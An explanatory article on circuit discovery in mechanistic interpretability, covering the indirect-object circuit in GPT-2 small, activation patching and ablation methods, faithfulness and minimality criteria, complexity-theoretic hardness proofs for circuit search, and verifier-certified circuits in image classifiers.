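# Scalability limits of circuit discovery in neural networks

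## What a circuit is and how one is tested

Circuit discovery is a technique for explaining how a trained neural network produces one of its behaviours. Training adjusts a network's parameters automatically, so developers generally do not know what procedure the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that procedure from the network's internals. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. A circuit is a small part of the network that researchers propose as the cause of a behaviour, and they test the proposal by interfering with the network while it runs. The technique has worked on small models and narrow tasks. How far it can go beyond them depends a good deal on what counts as a circuit and as a test.

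### The parts of a transformer

Most language models, including GPT-2 and its successors, are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector of numbers. At each token position, the model keeps a running sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage and colleagues call this sum the residual stream. Each layer "reads" from the stream by applying a linear map, computes a result, and "writes" by adding that result back. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token.

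Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream separately. A head moves information between token positions. One calculation determines which positions it takes information from (the positions it "attends" to), and another determines what it copies from them and how it writes the copy. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a wide row of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 MLP layers and 12 attention layers of 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

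A component is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit in the search, such as a layer, a head, a single neuron, or a head at one token position. An edge is a path from one component's output to another's input. An output stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a head in layer 2 can feed a head in layer 9 directly. The number of edges therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, counted about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small at the level of detail they chose. A circuit is a subset of these components or edges that researchers claim produces a given behaviour.

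### A circuit for finding the indirect object

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI), a task that many later papers use to test their methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, calls it the most-replicated task in the literature. GPT-2 small receives a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects.

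A metric is the number that measures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the correct name, and the model ranked the correct name higher 99.3% of the time. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer this metric to the probability of the right answer because components add to the residual stream and their contributions roughly add up in the logits too. They do not add up this way in probabilities, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both names equally.

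A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining one. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together carry out something like this procedure, and sorted them into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Number | Role on the example sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
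| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and write down its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using the output of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads ("S" for subject) | 4 | Pass the signal to the final "to" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
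| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Contribute little normally, but take over when the name movers are out of action |

If each head is counted only at the token position where it acts, these heads make up 1.1% of all head-position pairs. The account covers only attention. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers intact, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are removed.

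Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. The researchers started at the logits and worked backwards, looking first for heads that affect the output directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. At each stage they had to guess what the heads did and design an experiment to check. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five outputs over 95% of the time, against under 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they built six variants of the dataset to separate two signals, one for the subject's name and one for its position. They skipped some further checks for lack of time. They had chosen the task because it looked tractable. Their companion post, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, calls the approach "streetlight interpretability" and says the task is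 probably not representative of how easy interpretability is in general.

Conmy and colleagues compared several analyses of this kind and found a common workflow. Researchers choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric, and decide what counts as a component. Then they run repeated experiments to remove everything the behaviour does not depend on. They repeat the process with a changed dataset or finer units until the explanation satisfies them. Conmy and colleagues considered the amount of human inspection a major obstacle to work on larger models, and they automated the removal step.

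Explaining what each surviving component does has been slower to automate, and according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) it still largely requires people. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the components of six published circuits, the largest with 64 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, and let it run its own experiments. The agent averaged about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations came fairly close to the human ones but did not consistently match them. This result is hard to interpret because the agent's underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the published analyses. Some of the disagreement also came from problems with the human explanations. For example, a head that earlier researchers had labelled a previous-token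 head gave its highest attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

### One activation patch, step by step

Activation patching is the basic experiment in circuit discovery. A researcher copies a component's output on one input, called its activation, into a run on another input and measures the change in the metric. *PatchLens* (2026) describes the experiment as two prompts and three forward passes, where a forward pass is one run of the model from input to output.

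The clean prompt is the one that shows the behaviour, here "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt differs from it in the detail on which the behaviour depends. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" produces such a prompt, since the correct answer is then "John". To find out whether one of the name mover heads matters at the final token, a researcher would do the following:

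1. Run the corrupted prompt and save the head's output at the final "to".
2. Run the clean prompt untouched and record the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John". Suppose it is 3.5.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace the head's output at the final "to" with the saved one. All later layers now compute on the altered stream. Record the logit difference again. Suppose it is 2.5.

With these invented readings the head's effect is 1.0. In symbols, for a component *c* with activation *a*<sub>c</sub> and a metric *m*:

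effect(*c*) = *m*(clean) − *m*(clean, with *a*<sub>c</sub> taken from the corrupted run)

Each patched run measures the effect of one head at one position for one pair of prompts. The example sentence has 14 tokens, so a sweep over all 144 heads at every position takes 2,016 patched runs, and a serious study repeats the sweep for many pairs. Attribution patching avoids most of this computation by estimating the effects from a gradient.

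The patch above copies a corrupted activation into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. It tests whether the activation is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising copies a clean activation into the corrupted run and tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The two can give different results. Suppose a component C gives the right answer only if A and B are both intact. Noising either one breaks the answer, so noising finds both, but denoising A alone does not restore the answer because B is still corrupted. If C needs only one of the two, noising A has no effect because B is still intact, but denoising either one restores the answer. Real transformers contain both arrangements. A head that depends on an earlier head is an example of the first, and a head with a backup is an example of the second. A score of zero in one direction is therefore weak evidence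 that a component does nothing.

The choice of corrupted prompt matters as much. Both prompts in the example repeat a name, so a component that only detects whether a name is repeated gives the same output on both, and the test misses it. A corrupted prompt with three different names would reveal it.

Patching a component also measures its combined effect through every later route. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to test a single edge. They changed the output of one head, held all other heads at their original values, and recorded the input that the receiving component would then get. In a final run, they replaced only that component's input with the recorded one. They averaged each result over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

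### Switching off the rest of the network

Testing a whole circuit means disabling everything outside it. This is done by ablation, which replaces a component's activation with a value that should carry no information about the task. Zero ablation, the simplest kind, sets the activation to zero. However, later components may rely on an activation's average level as if it were a constant, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation uses the average activation over a set of inputs. Resample ablation uses the activation from another input, so it is the noising patch described above, applied to any number of components. The usual argument for it, which Conmy and colleagues cite, is that zeros and averages push a network into states that no real input would produce. An older method adds random noise to the token vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda write that it has largely dropped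 out of use, partly because the model can still recover the answer if there is slightly too little noise.

A component's measured importance depends on what replaces its activation, and a poor replacement can hide a whole class of heads. According to the companion post, Wang and colleagues at first replaced activations with their averages over the IOI sentences themselves. Every one of those sentences repeats a name, so the average activation of a duplicate-token head still contained information about the repetition, and ablating these heads seemed to do almost nothing. The researchers then switched to averages over sentences with three different names, computed separately for each template to keep the grammar constant.

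### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*C*) the average logit difference when everything outside *C* is ablated. Wang and colleagues set three criteria.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour, measured by the gap |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|. For the IOI circuit, the gap was 0.46 out of the model's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit on its own kept 87% of the difference. Wang and colleagues also scored a smaller circuit without the backup heads, the negative heads and the weaker members of two other classes. It had 13 heads, half as many, yet its gap was only 0.1, so faithfulness alone is not enough to identify the right circuit. Heads that lower the metric make this problem worse, because an analyst who misses them gets a better score.

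The completeness criterion is meant to catch such omissions. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. In a circuit without the backups, it would have collapsed. The criterion therefore requires |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| to be small for every subset *K* of the circuit, so that the circuit and the model behave alike when the same heads are disabled in both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and each would need its own evaluation over the dataset, so the researchers tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. A greedy search added heads to *K* one at a time to make the gap as large as possible. It found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the best-studied circuit in the literature is incomplete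 by this standard.

Minimality requires that for each component *v* there be some subset *K* of the other components such that removing *v* after *K* makes a large difference, measured by |*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|. The test removes *K* first because components can be redundant. A backup head, for example, does little until the name movers are removed. All 26 heads in the IOI circuit passed, though for some the difference was as little as 1% of the original logit difference. In a stricter sense, a *minimal circuit* is a faithful circuit from which nothing can be removed without losing the behaviour. The IOI circuit is not minimal in this sense, because 13 of its heads are together faithful without the rest. A minimal circuit also need not be the smallest possible one, and Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest.

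### Listed inputs and all inputs

All of these figures are averages over sentences that the researchers generated. A circuit is local if the claim about it covers a list of inputs, and global if the claim covers every possible input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) makes the same distinction for explanations based on input variables. A set of variables is locally sufficient if fixing them at their values in one input determines the output, whatever values the other variables take, and globally sufficient if this holds for every input.

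The IOI circuit applies to a specific set of sentence templates, and small departures from them can change the model's behavior. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence repeating the indirect object ("Mary had a good day"), so that both names occurred twice, the logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Averages also hide variation within the templates. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* reports that the model, run on all 9 million sentences that fit one ordering of the original templates, fails the task for a noticeable share of the names, including "Lisa". In their companion post, Wang and colleagues say they suspect that subtly different circuits handle different templates, and that theirs was only the most active one.

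Testing a circuit on nine million sentences shows how it behaves only on those sentences. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows more than 10<sup>65</sup> strings of 14 tokens, so nobody can establish a claim about every possible input by running them all. Establishing one would take a mathematical argument about the network. Researchers have explained a few very small models on every input in their training distribution, but Conmy and colleagues judged in 2023 that this was intractable for language models.

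### Features and neurons

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and a network may not devote a single head or neuron to each one. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define a feature as a unit of representation that does not break down into simpler independent factors. Researchers often take it to be a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons. A polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated features, such as cats and cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap slightly. A layer with *n* neurons has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. The overlapping features interfere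 with each other, but this does little harm when few of them are active at once. Bereska and Gavves also list other possible causes of polysemantic neurons, including features that are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons.

### Three obstacles to scale

The most obvious difficulty is the number of candidate circuits. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup> subsets, and its 32,000 edges have about 10<sup>9,633</sup>. Trying them all is infeasible, so circuit discovery needs a reliable shortcut. Proofs in complexity theory address what any algorithm can achieve in the worst case. Trained networks may be easier to search than the worst case, but testing this requires running search algorithms on real models and measuring their running time and memory use.

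A faster search would not solve the problem of choosing the unit. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks do not naturally divide into their architectural parts, and that attention heads are polysemantic just as neurons are. A circuit made of such units includes machinery for tasks other than the one being studied. Toy models help because researchers build in the features and so know which neurons share them. To find out whether trained models look the same, researchers have to inspect both their neurons and the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few entries from a large dictionary.

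The accuracy of the scores matters more as models grow, because exact patching needs a separate run for every component and researchers use estimates instead. They can measure the error in these estimates by comparing them with exact interventions. To find out whether the errors lead to a wrong circuit, however, they need small networks whose circuit is known in advance, or benchmarks and faithfulness tests on larger networks. Case studies of large models face all three obstacles at once. They are the most realistic evidence available, but when one fails, it is often hard to tell which obstacle caused the failure.

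## Proofs about the size of the search

A network with *n* components has 2<sup>n</sup> candidate circuits, because each component is either in the circuit or out of it. If the components are GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, there are 2<sup>156</sup> candidates, or about 9 × 10<sup>46</sup>. Exhaustive testing is impractical even with far fewer components. At 1,000 tests a second, testing all 2<sup>40</sup> subsets of 40 components would take about 35 years.

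Limiting the search to small circuits can still leave too many to test. There are about 1.8 × 10<sup>15</sup> ways to choose exactly ten of the 156 components, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 56,000 years.

However, a huge number of candidates does not prove that a problem is hard. The number of possible routes between two cities also grows exponentially with the number of road junctions, yet navigation software finds the shortest one quickly. Every stretch of a shortest route is itself a shortest route between its endpoints, so the software can build the route from shorter ones and skip nearly all the candidates. If circuit discovery had a similar shortcut, the size of the search space would not matter much. To rule out such a shortcut, a proof must cover every possible algorithm.

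### Components that cover for each other

One shortcut is to ablate the components one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. For 156 components this takes 156 tests, and it would work if each component contributed independently of the others.

Suppose instead that two components *a* and *b* both output 1, and a later component computes *y* = max(*a*, *b*). Setting either to zero leaves *y* at 1, but setting both to zero makes *y* 0. Each component looks useless when tested alone, although the network needs one of them. The backup heads in GPT-2 small behave roughly this way, and researchers call the general tendency self-repair.

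This small network has two minimal circuits, one with *a* and one with *b*. If a behaviour depends on *k* separate pairs of this kind, choosing one member from each pair gives a minimal circuit, so there are 2<sup>k</sup> of them. Twenty pairs give over a million. They all reproduce the output equally well, so a researcher who finds one has no grounds for calling it *the* circuit.

Separate pairs are still easy to handle. A program can remove components one at a time, test after each removal, and put back any component whose removal broke the behaviour. It will end up with one member of each pair. When pairs overlap, this method can keep far more components than necessary. Suppose that *b* forms a pair with each of a hundred other components, and the behaviour needs at least one member of every pair. Keeping *b* alone is enough, but if the program removes *b* first, it has to keep all hundred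 of the others. The result is a minimal circuit, because nothing can be removed from it, but it is a hundred times as large as it needs to be.

Choosing the fewest components that include at least one member of every pair is a classic problem called vertex cover. The name comes from drawing the components as dots, or vertices, and the pairs as lines between them. No known algorithm solves it quickly for every arrangement of pairs.

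### Degrees of hardness

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the input. A problem counts as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes much longer. Vertex cover is in NP because a program can quickly confirm that each pair has a member in the proposed set. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Vertex cover and thousands of other problems are NP-complete. A fast algorithm for any one of them would lead to fast algorithms for all of them. Decades of work have not produced one, and most computer scientists believe none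 exists, although nobody has proved it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems but may not be in NP.

For some problems, even checking a candidate circuit is hard. Suppose a researcher wants a circuit that agrees with the model on every possible input. To confirm a candidate, she has to show that no input makes the two disagree, and the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. Ruling out every counterexample is typical of problems in the class coNP. The full search must determine whether *there is* a circuit that matches the model *for all* inputs, much as a chess player looks for a move that works against every reply. Problems with this structure belong to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, written Σ₂ᵖ.

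NP-complete problems differ in how much easier they become when part of the input is small. If a vertex cover problem has a solution with at most *k* components, a program can find it by taking any pair that has no member in the set yet, trying each of the two components, and repeating. After *k* choices it has tried at most 2<sup>k</sup> combinations. For *k* = 10 that is 1,024, whether the network has a hundred components or a million. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if the exponential growth in its running time can be confined in this way to one quantity that stays small in practice. Theorists do not expect any such method to exist for fixed-parameter intractable problems. The available algorithms take roughly *n*<sup>k</sup> steps, where *n* is the number of components in the network, so their running time grows faster with network size as *k* increases.

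A researcher might also settle for a circuit slightly larger than the smallest. Vertex cover is fairly easy in this respect too, because going through the pairs and keeping both members of any pair not yet covered never uses more than twice the necessary number. A problem is inapproximable to a given standard of closeness if no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a solution that meets it.

### Which circuit queries are hard

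Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out where many versions of circuit discovery fall on this scale. They studied MLPs and treated each neuron as a component. Given a network *M*, one input vector *x* and a size limit *u*, their basic problem is to find a circuit *C* of at most *u* neurons that gives the same output as the network, *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*), or to report that there is none. The circuit must work in isolation, with the other neurons in effect set to zero. Without the size limit the problem would be trivial, because the whole network would be a valid answer.

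They proved that this problem is NP-complete. It is in NP because checking a proposed circuit takes only one run of the model and one of the circuit. The overlapping pairs above help explain why finding the circuit is hard. For example, a network could have a row of neurons, a second row in which each neuron fires if at least one of two neurons in the first row does, and an output neuron that fires only if the whole second row does. The smallest circuit for this network contains a smallest vertex cover, so a fast general method for finding the smallest circuit would also solve vertex cover.

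This network has only four layers, counting its input, and the hardness proofs of Adolfi and colleagues also work with four. Making a network shallower therefore does not make the search tractable. The problem stays fixed-parameter intractable even if the depth, the numbers of input and output neurons, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small at once. In the hard cases the layers are wide, so the few neurons that matter have to be found among a great many candidates.

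There is also no polynomial-time algorithm that can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one, or get arbitrarily close to the smallest size given more computing time. The proofs also rule out three kinds of probabilistic algorithm: those that are always fast and wrong in only a small number of cases, those that are always fast and right with high probability, and those that are always right and fast with high probability. All of these results rest on standard unproven assumptions such as P ≠ NP. They do not by themselves exclude a looser guarantee, such as a circuit at most ten times the smallest size.

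The global version of the problem, in which the circuit must match the model on every possible input, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It is strictly harder than the single-input version unless the first two levels of the polynomial hierarchy are the same. Adolfi and colleagues offer this gap as a partial explanation for "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but fails on other inputs. The gap may contribute, but a simpler explanation is that selecting a circuit for its performance on some inputs gives no particular reason to expect it to work on others, which would be true even if global circuits were easy to find.

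Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied the removal of a model's inputs, whereas the other results concern its internal parts. He proved that checking whether even one input can be removed without changing any decision is coNP-complete when the decisions come from a compact circuit in the ordinary computing sense. He also tested a digit classifier that reads an image as sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all of its predictions on 510 held-out images, but fifteen were needed over all 4<sup>16</sup> (about 4.3 billion) combinations. For each of the four additional blocks, Simas gives a pair of inputs that differ only in blocks left out of the smaller set but receive different predictions. The check was feasible because this classifier is a decision tree, whose branches divide the possible inputs into a manageable number of regions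 with one prediction each. Some of the combinations look nothing like digits, so which number is relevant depends on the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

Counting circuits is harder still. The class #P contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem, which can be hard even when finding one solution is trivial. For example, the set of all components covers every pair, but counting all the sets that do so is #P-complete. Adolfi and colleagues proved that counting sufficient circuits is #P-complete for a given input and #P-hard for all inputs. They were interested in the count because it would show whether good circuits are so common that a rough search would probably find one.

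The table gives their results for the main queries.

| What the search has to find | For given inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that reproduces the output alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| The same, with the circuit also minimal | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A minimal circuit of any size | Open | Open |
| The number of sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |
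| A small set of neurons whose ablation changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set of neurons whose patching carries over another input's output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether a behaviour survives the loss of any few neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Neurons that fire for one set of inputs and not for another | Polynomial time | Open |

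The patching query is the closest to what researchers do with language models. The task, a form of denoising, is to find a small set of neurons such that copying their activations from one input into runs on other inputs always produces the first input's output. This task is as hard as the version with zero ablation, so the hardness does not come from the much-criticised choice of zero as the replacement value.

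Two entries in the table are more encouraging. Finding neurons that respond to one set of inputs and not another is easy, because a program only has to run the inputs and read off the activations. The result shows what a neuron responds to, but not how it affects the output. The robustness query is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the set being tested. To check whether a behaviour on one sentence survives removing any combination of 26 particular heads, a researcher can try all 67 million subsets. At 1,000 runs a second this takes about 19 hours, and the number of subsets would be the same in a model with a thousand times as many heads.

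The third row of the table bears on the scope of the proofs. The hardness results for minimal circuits apply when there is a limit on circuit size. Nobody has settled whether it is hard to find a minimal circuit of *any* size, even for one input, though such a circuit would be good enough for many purposes.

### Circuits with one known breaking point

Adolfi and colleagues also showed that an algorithm can always quickly find a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which reproduces the model's output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal makes the circuit fail. This requirement is weaker than the one for a minimal circuit, in which every neuron has this property.

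The method relies on the fact that the whole network reproduces its own output and the empty set does not. List the neurons in any order and imagine removing them one after another. The behaviour is intact at the start and gone at the end, so at some point a single removal must break it. To find such a point without testing every step, a program can use bisection:

1. Remove the first half of the list and test whether what is left still gives the right output.
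2. If it does, keep that half removed and look for the breaking point further down the list. If it does not, look for it within the half just removed.
3. Halve the remaining range in the same way until it contains one neuron.

At every stage of the search, the behaviour works at one end of the range and fails at the other. When the ends are one neuron apart, the working circuit is quasi-minimal and that neuron is its breaking point. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of components. The search takes 8 tests for GPT-2 small's heads and MLP layers, 15 for its 32,000 edges, and 20 for a million neurons. Even if the behaviour comes and goes several times along the list, the method still finds one of the places where it breaks.

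The method is fast, but it may return a large circuit. If the first neuron on the list is indispensable, every test fails, and the program returns the whole network with that neuron as the breaking point, which is correct but useless. Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to guide the search towards smaller circuits, such as by putting the neurons that seem least important first. The theorem doesn't guarantee how well this works. The breaking point is also indispensable only to the circuit, not necessarily to the full network. In the max(*a*, *b*) example, the method might remove *a* and return *b* as indispensable, although the full network works without *b*.

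They use this result to explain the mixed record of the ACDC algorithm, which Conmy and colleagues introduced and which removes components one at a time when doing so has little effect. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why some circuits look convincing but contain superfluous parts or fail on new inputs. The explanation fits, but a poor metric or a badly chosen corrupted prompt could cause the same problems, and the proofs cannot show which cause is responsible.

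### From the worst case to trained networks

An NP-completeness proof establishes that some instances of a problem are hard. Here the hard instances are networks that a mathematician has wired so that their circuits encode a difficult puzzle, and training might never produce such networks. SAT, the problem of finding values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a long list of conditions, is also NP-complete, yet programs called SAT solvers routinely solve industrial cases with huge numbers of variables. Because the search for a sufficient circuit on given inputs is NP-complete, it can be translated efficiently into a SAT problem, and Adolfi and colleagues raise the possibility of using these solvers. The search for global circuits has no such translation unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

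The proofs also assume a setting that differs from practice. They require the circuit's output to equal the model's, and some of them use networks with binary inputs and outputs. A researcher who studies GPT-2, by contrast, accepts an approximate match, averaged over many prompts. Adolfi and colleagues write that continuous outputs do not necessarily make the problems easier, but they leave approximation in the output for future work. Their components are single neurons in an MLP. Since transformers contain MLPs, the results bear on searches for individual neurons in language models, but less directly on searches over attention heads. Treating a whole head or layer as one component makes *n* much smaller but gives a coarser explanation.

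Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis by arguing that so little is known about the structure of trained networks that it makes sense to ask first what is possible without assuming any. They concede that real networks could have a structure that makes general search easy, such as redundancy, where many small circuits for the same behaviour give a search many targets. But they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary, and their performance varies widely between tasks. They even suggest that the worst case captures a lower bound on real-world difficulty.

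That last claim is too strong. A worst-case proof does not show that typical instances are hard, and the failure of a few heuristics does not show that the instances were hard for every algorithm. They also cite theoretical limits on heuristics for intractable problems, but these limits concern the number of instances on which a heuristic fails, not the fraction. The number of possible networks grows exponentially with their size, so a method could fail on a rapidly growing number of them and still succeed on nearly all, including the ones that people train. The argument does put a burden of proof on anyone who expects a general-purpose method to scale. Such a method has to exploit some property of trained networks, and nobody has yet identified one that would be sufficient.

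### Circuits with a certificate

Neural network verifiers make it possible to prove that a particular circuit is faithful. These programs establish whether a network's output stays within given bounds for every input in a region. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used one to search for circuits in image classifiers.

Their first guarantee covers changes to the input. They take a set of images and, around each one, the region of all images that differ from it by at most a small amount. For every point *z* in these regions, the circuit's output has to stay within a tolerance *δ* of the model's:

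‖*f*<sub>C</sub>(*z*) − *f*<sub>G</sub>(*z*)‖ ≤ *δ*

Here *f*<sub>G</sub> is the full model and *f*<sub>C</sub> is the circuit with everything outside it fixed at constant values. Each region contains infinitely many points, so sampling cannot prove the inequality. Because a verifier normally examines one network at a time, Hadad and colleagues join the model and a copy of the circuit into a single network, feed both the same image, and have the verifier bound the difference between their outputs. Their verifier, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output across the region and passes these bounds forward from layer to layer. If the final bounds are too loose to show whether the inequality holds, it divides the problem into cases and calculates tighter bounds.

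A second guarantee, for ablation, is that the circuit stays faithful when the components outside it are set to any values that inputs from a chosen region could produce. This goes further than testing with zeros, averages or a sample of activations.

To find a circuit, Hadad and colleagues started with the full model and removed one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier certified the smaller circuit. They compared this with the same procedure using ordinary tests on sampled inputs instead of the verifier, and produced a circuit for each of 100 batches of images per dataset. The components were neurons in the handwritten-digit classifier; in the other three classifiers, they were convolutional filters, which each detect a local pattern in an image.

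| Dataset | Time with sampling | Time with verifier | Average size, sampling / verifier | Robust circuits, sampling / verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% / 100% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% / 100% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% / 100% |
| TaxiNet (images from a taxiing aircraft) | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% / 100% |

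The 100% figures are guaranteed because the procedure accepts only certified circuits. The low figures for sampling are more informative. Most of the circuits that passed ordinary tests failed on inputs very close to the images on which they had passed. Making them robust took only one to three more components on average. Certification took about 2,000 to 18,000 times as much computing time as sampling. In the ablation experiments, only 33% to 63% of the circuits found with zeros or averages were robust, and the verified search took up to 90 minutes per circuit.

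### Four meanings of "minimal"

Removing one component at a time does not always produce a minimal circuit, even if every test is perfect. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with six components whose outputs are combined by XOR, an operation that gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network has two binary inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Component *v*₁ outputs *x*₂, *v*₂ and *v*₃ both output *x*₁, *v*₄ and *v*₅ both output the XOR of *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *v*₆ always outputs 0. The duplicates cancel, so the network outputs *x*₂.

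| Kind of minimality | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | *v*₁ to *v*₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | *v*₁, *v*₂, *v*₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any component or group of components breaks it | *v*₂, *v*₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | *v*₁ |

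In the second example, removing *v*₂ alone spoils the output because nothing is left to cancel *v*₃, but removing both is harmless. A program that tests only single removals will never discover this. The max(*a*, *b*) example had the reverse problem, since each component looked useless but the pair was vital. Cancellation can also occur outside XOR, whenever some components push the output up and others push it down.

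When researchers say that nothing can be removed from a circuit, they usually mean that it is subset-minimal. The one-at-a-time search is certain to find such a circuit if faithfulness is *monotonic*, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Faithfulness under zero ablation is not monotonic, as the example shows. Hadad and colleagues proved that faithfulness is monotonic under certain conditions when their two guarantees are combined. If a circuit works whatever values the other components take within their possible range, adding one of those components back only sets it to a value that the guarantee already covers. The proof requires that the ablation range include every value the input region can produce, and that any mixture of activations from different inputs be a combination that some single input could also produce. The second condition is demanding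 because activations in the later layers of an ordinary network depend on those in earlier layers and cannot be mixed freely.

When faithfulness is monotonic, an algorithm can also find the smallest circuit without listing every candidate. A blocking set is a group of components whose joint removal from the full model breaks the behaviour. In the first example, *a* and *b* form a blocking set. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set, and the smallest collection that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. (If all the blocking sets are pairs, this is the vertex cover problem again.) The algorithm looks for blocking sets of one component, then two, then three, and passes them to a solver called RC2, which finds the smallest collection that includes a member of each. The size of this collection is a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit, so if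 the verifier certifies the collection as faithful, no smaller circuit exists. In some runs, the size of the circuit from the one-at-a-time search matched this bound, which proved the circuit optimal.

This approach solves an NP-complete problem in practice, which supports the view that worst-case difficulty alone doesn't determine whether a search is practical. But it works because the networks are small. With three-component blocking sets, GPT-2 small's 32,000 edges would give up to 5.5 trillion groups to check, each requiring a verifier call. The one-at-a-time search needs only one call per component, so its main obstacle on larger models is the computation each call takes. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards.

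Certifying a small region around an input is also less useful for text than for images. The region around a photograph contains slightly altered versions that a classifier might receive, but most points close to a token's vector do not correspond to any token. A certificate for a region around a text input would therefore cover many inputs that can never occur, and it would not cover a sentence with one word changed unless the region were large enough to include the new word's vector.

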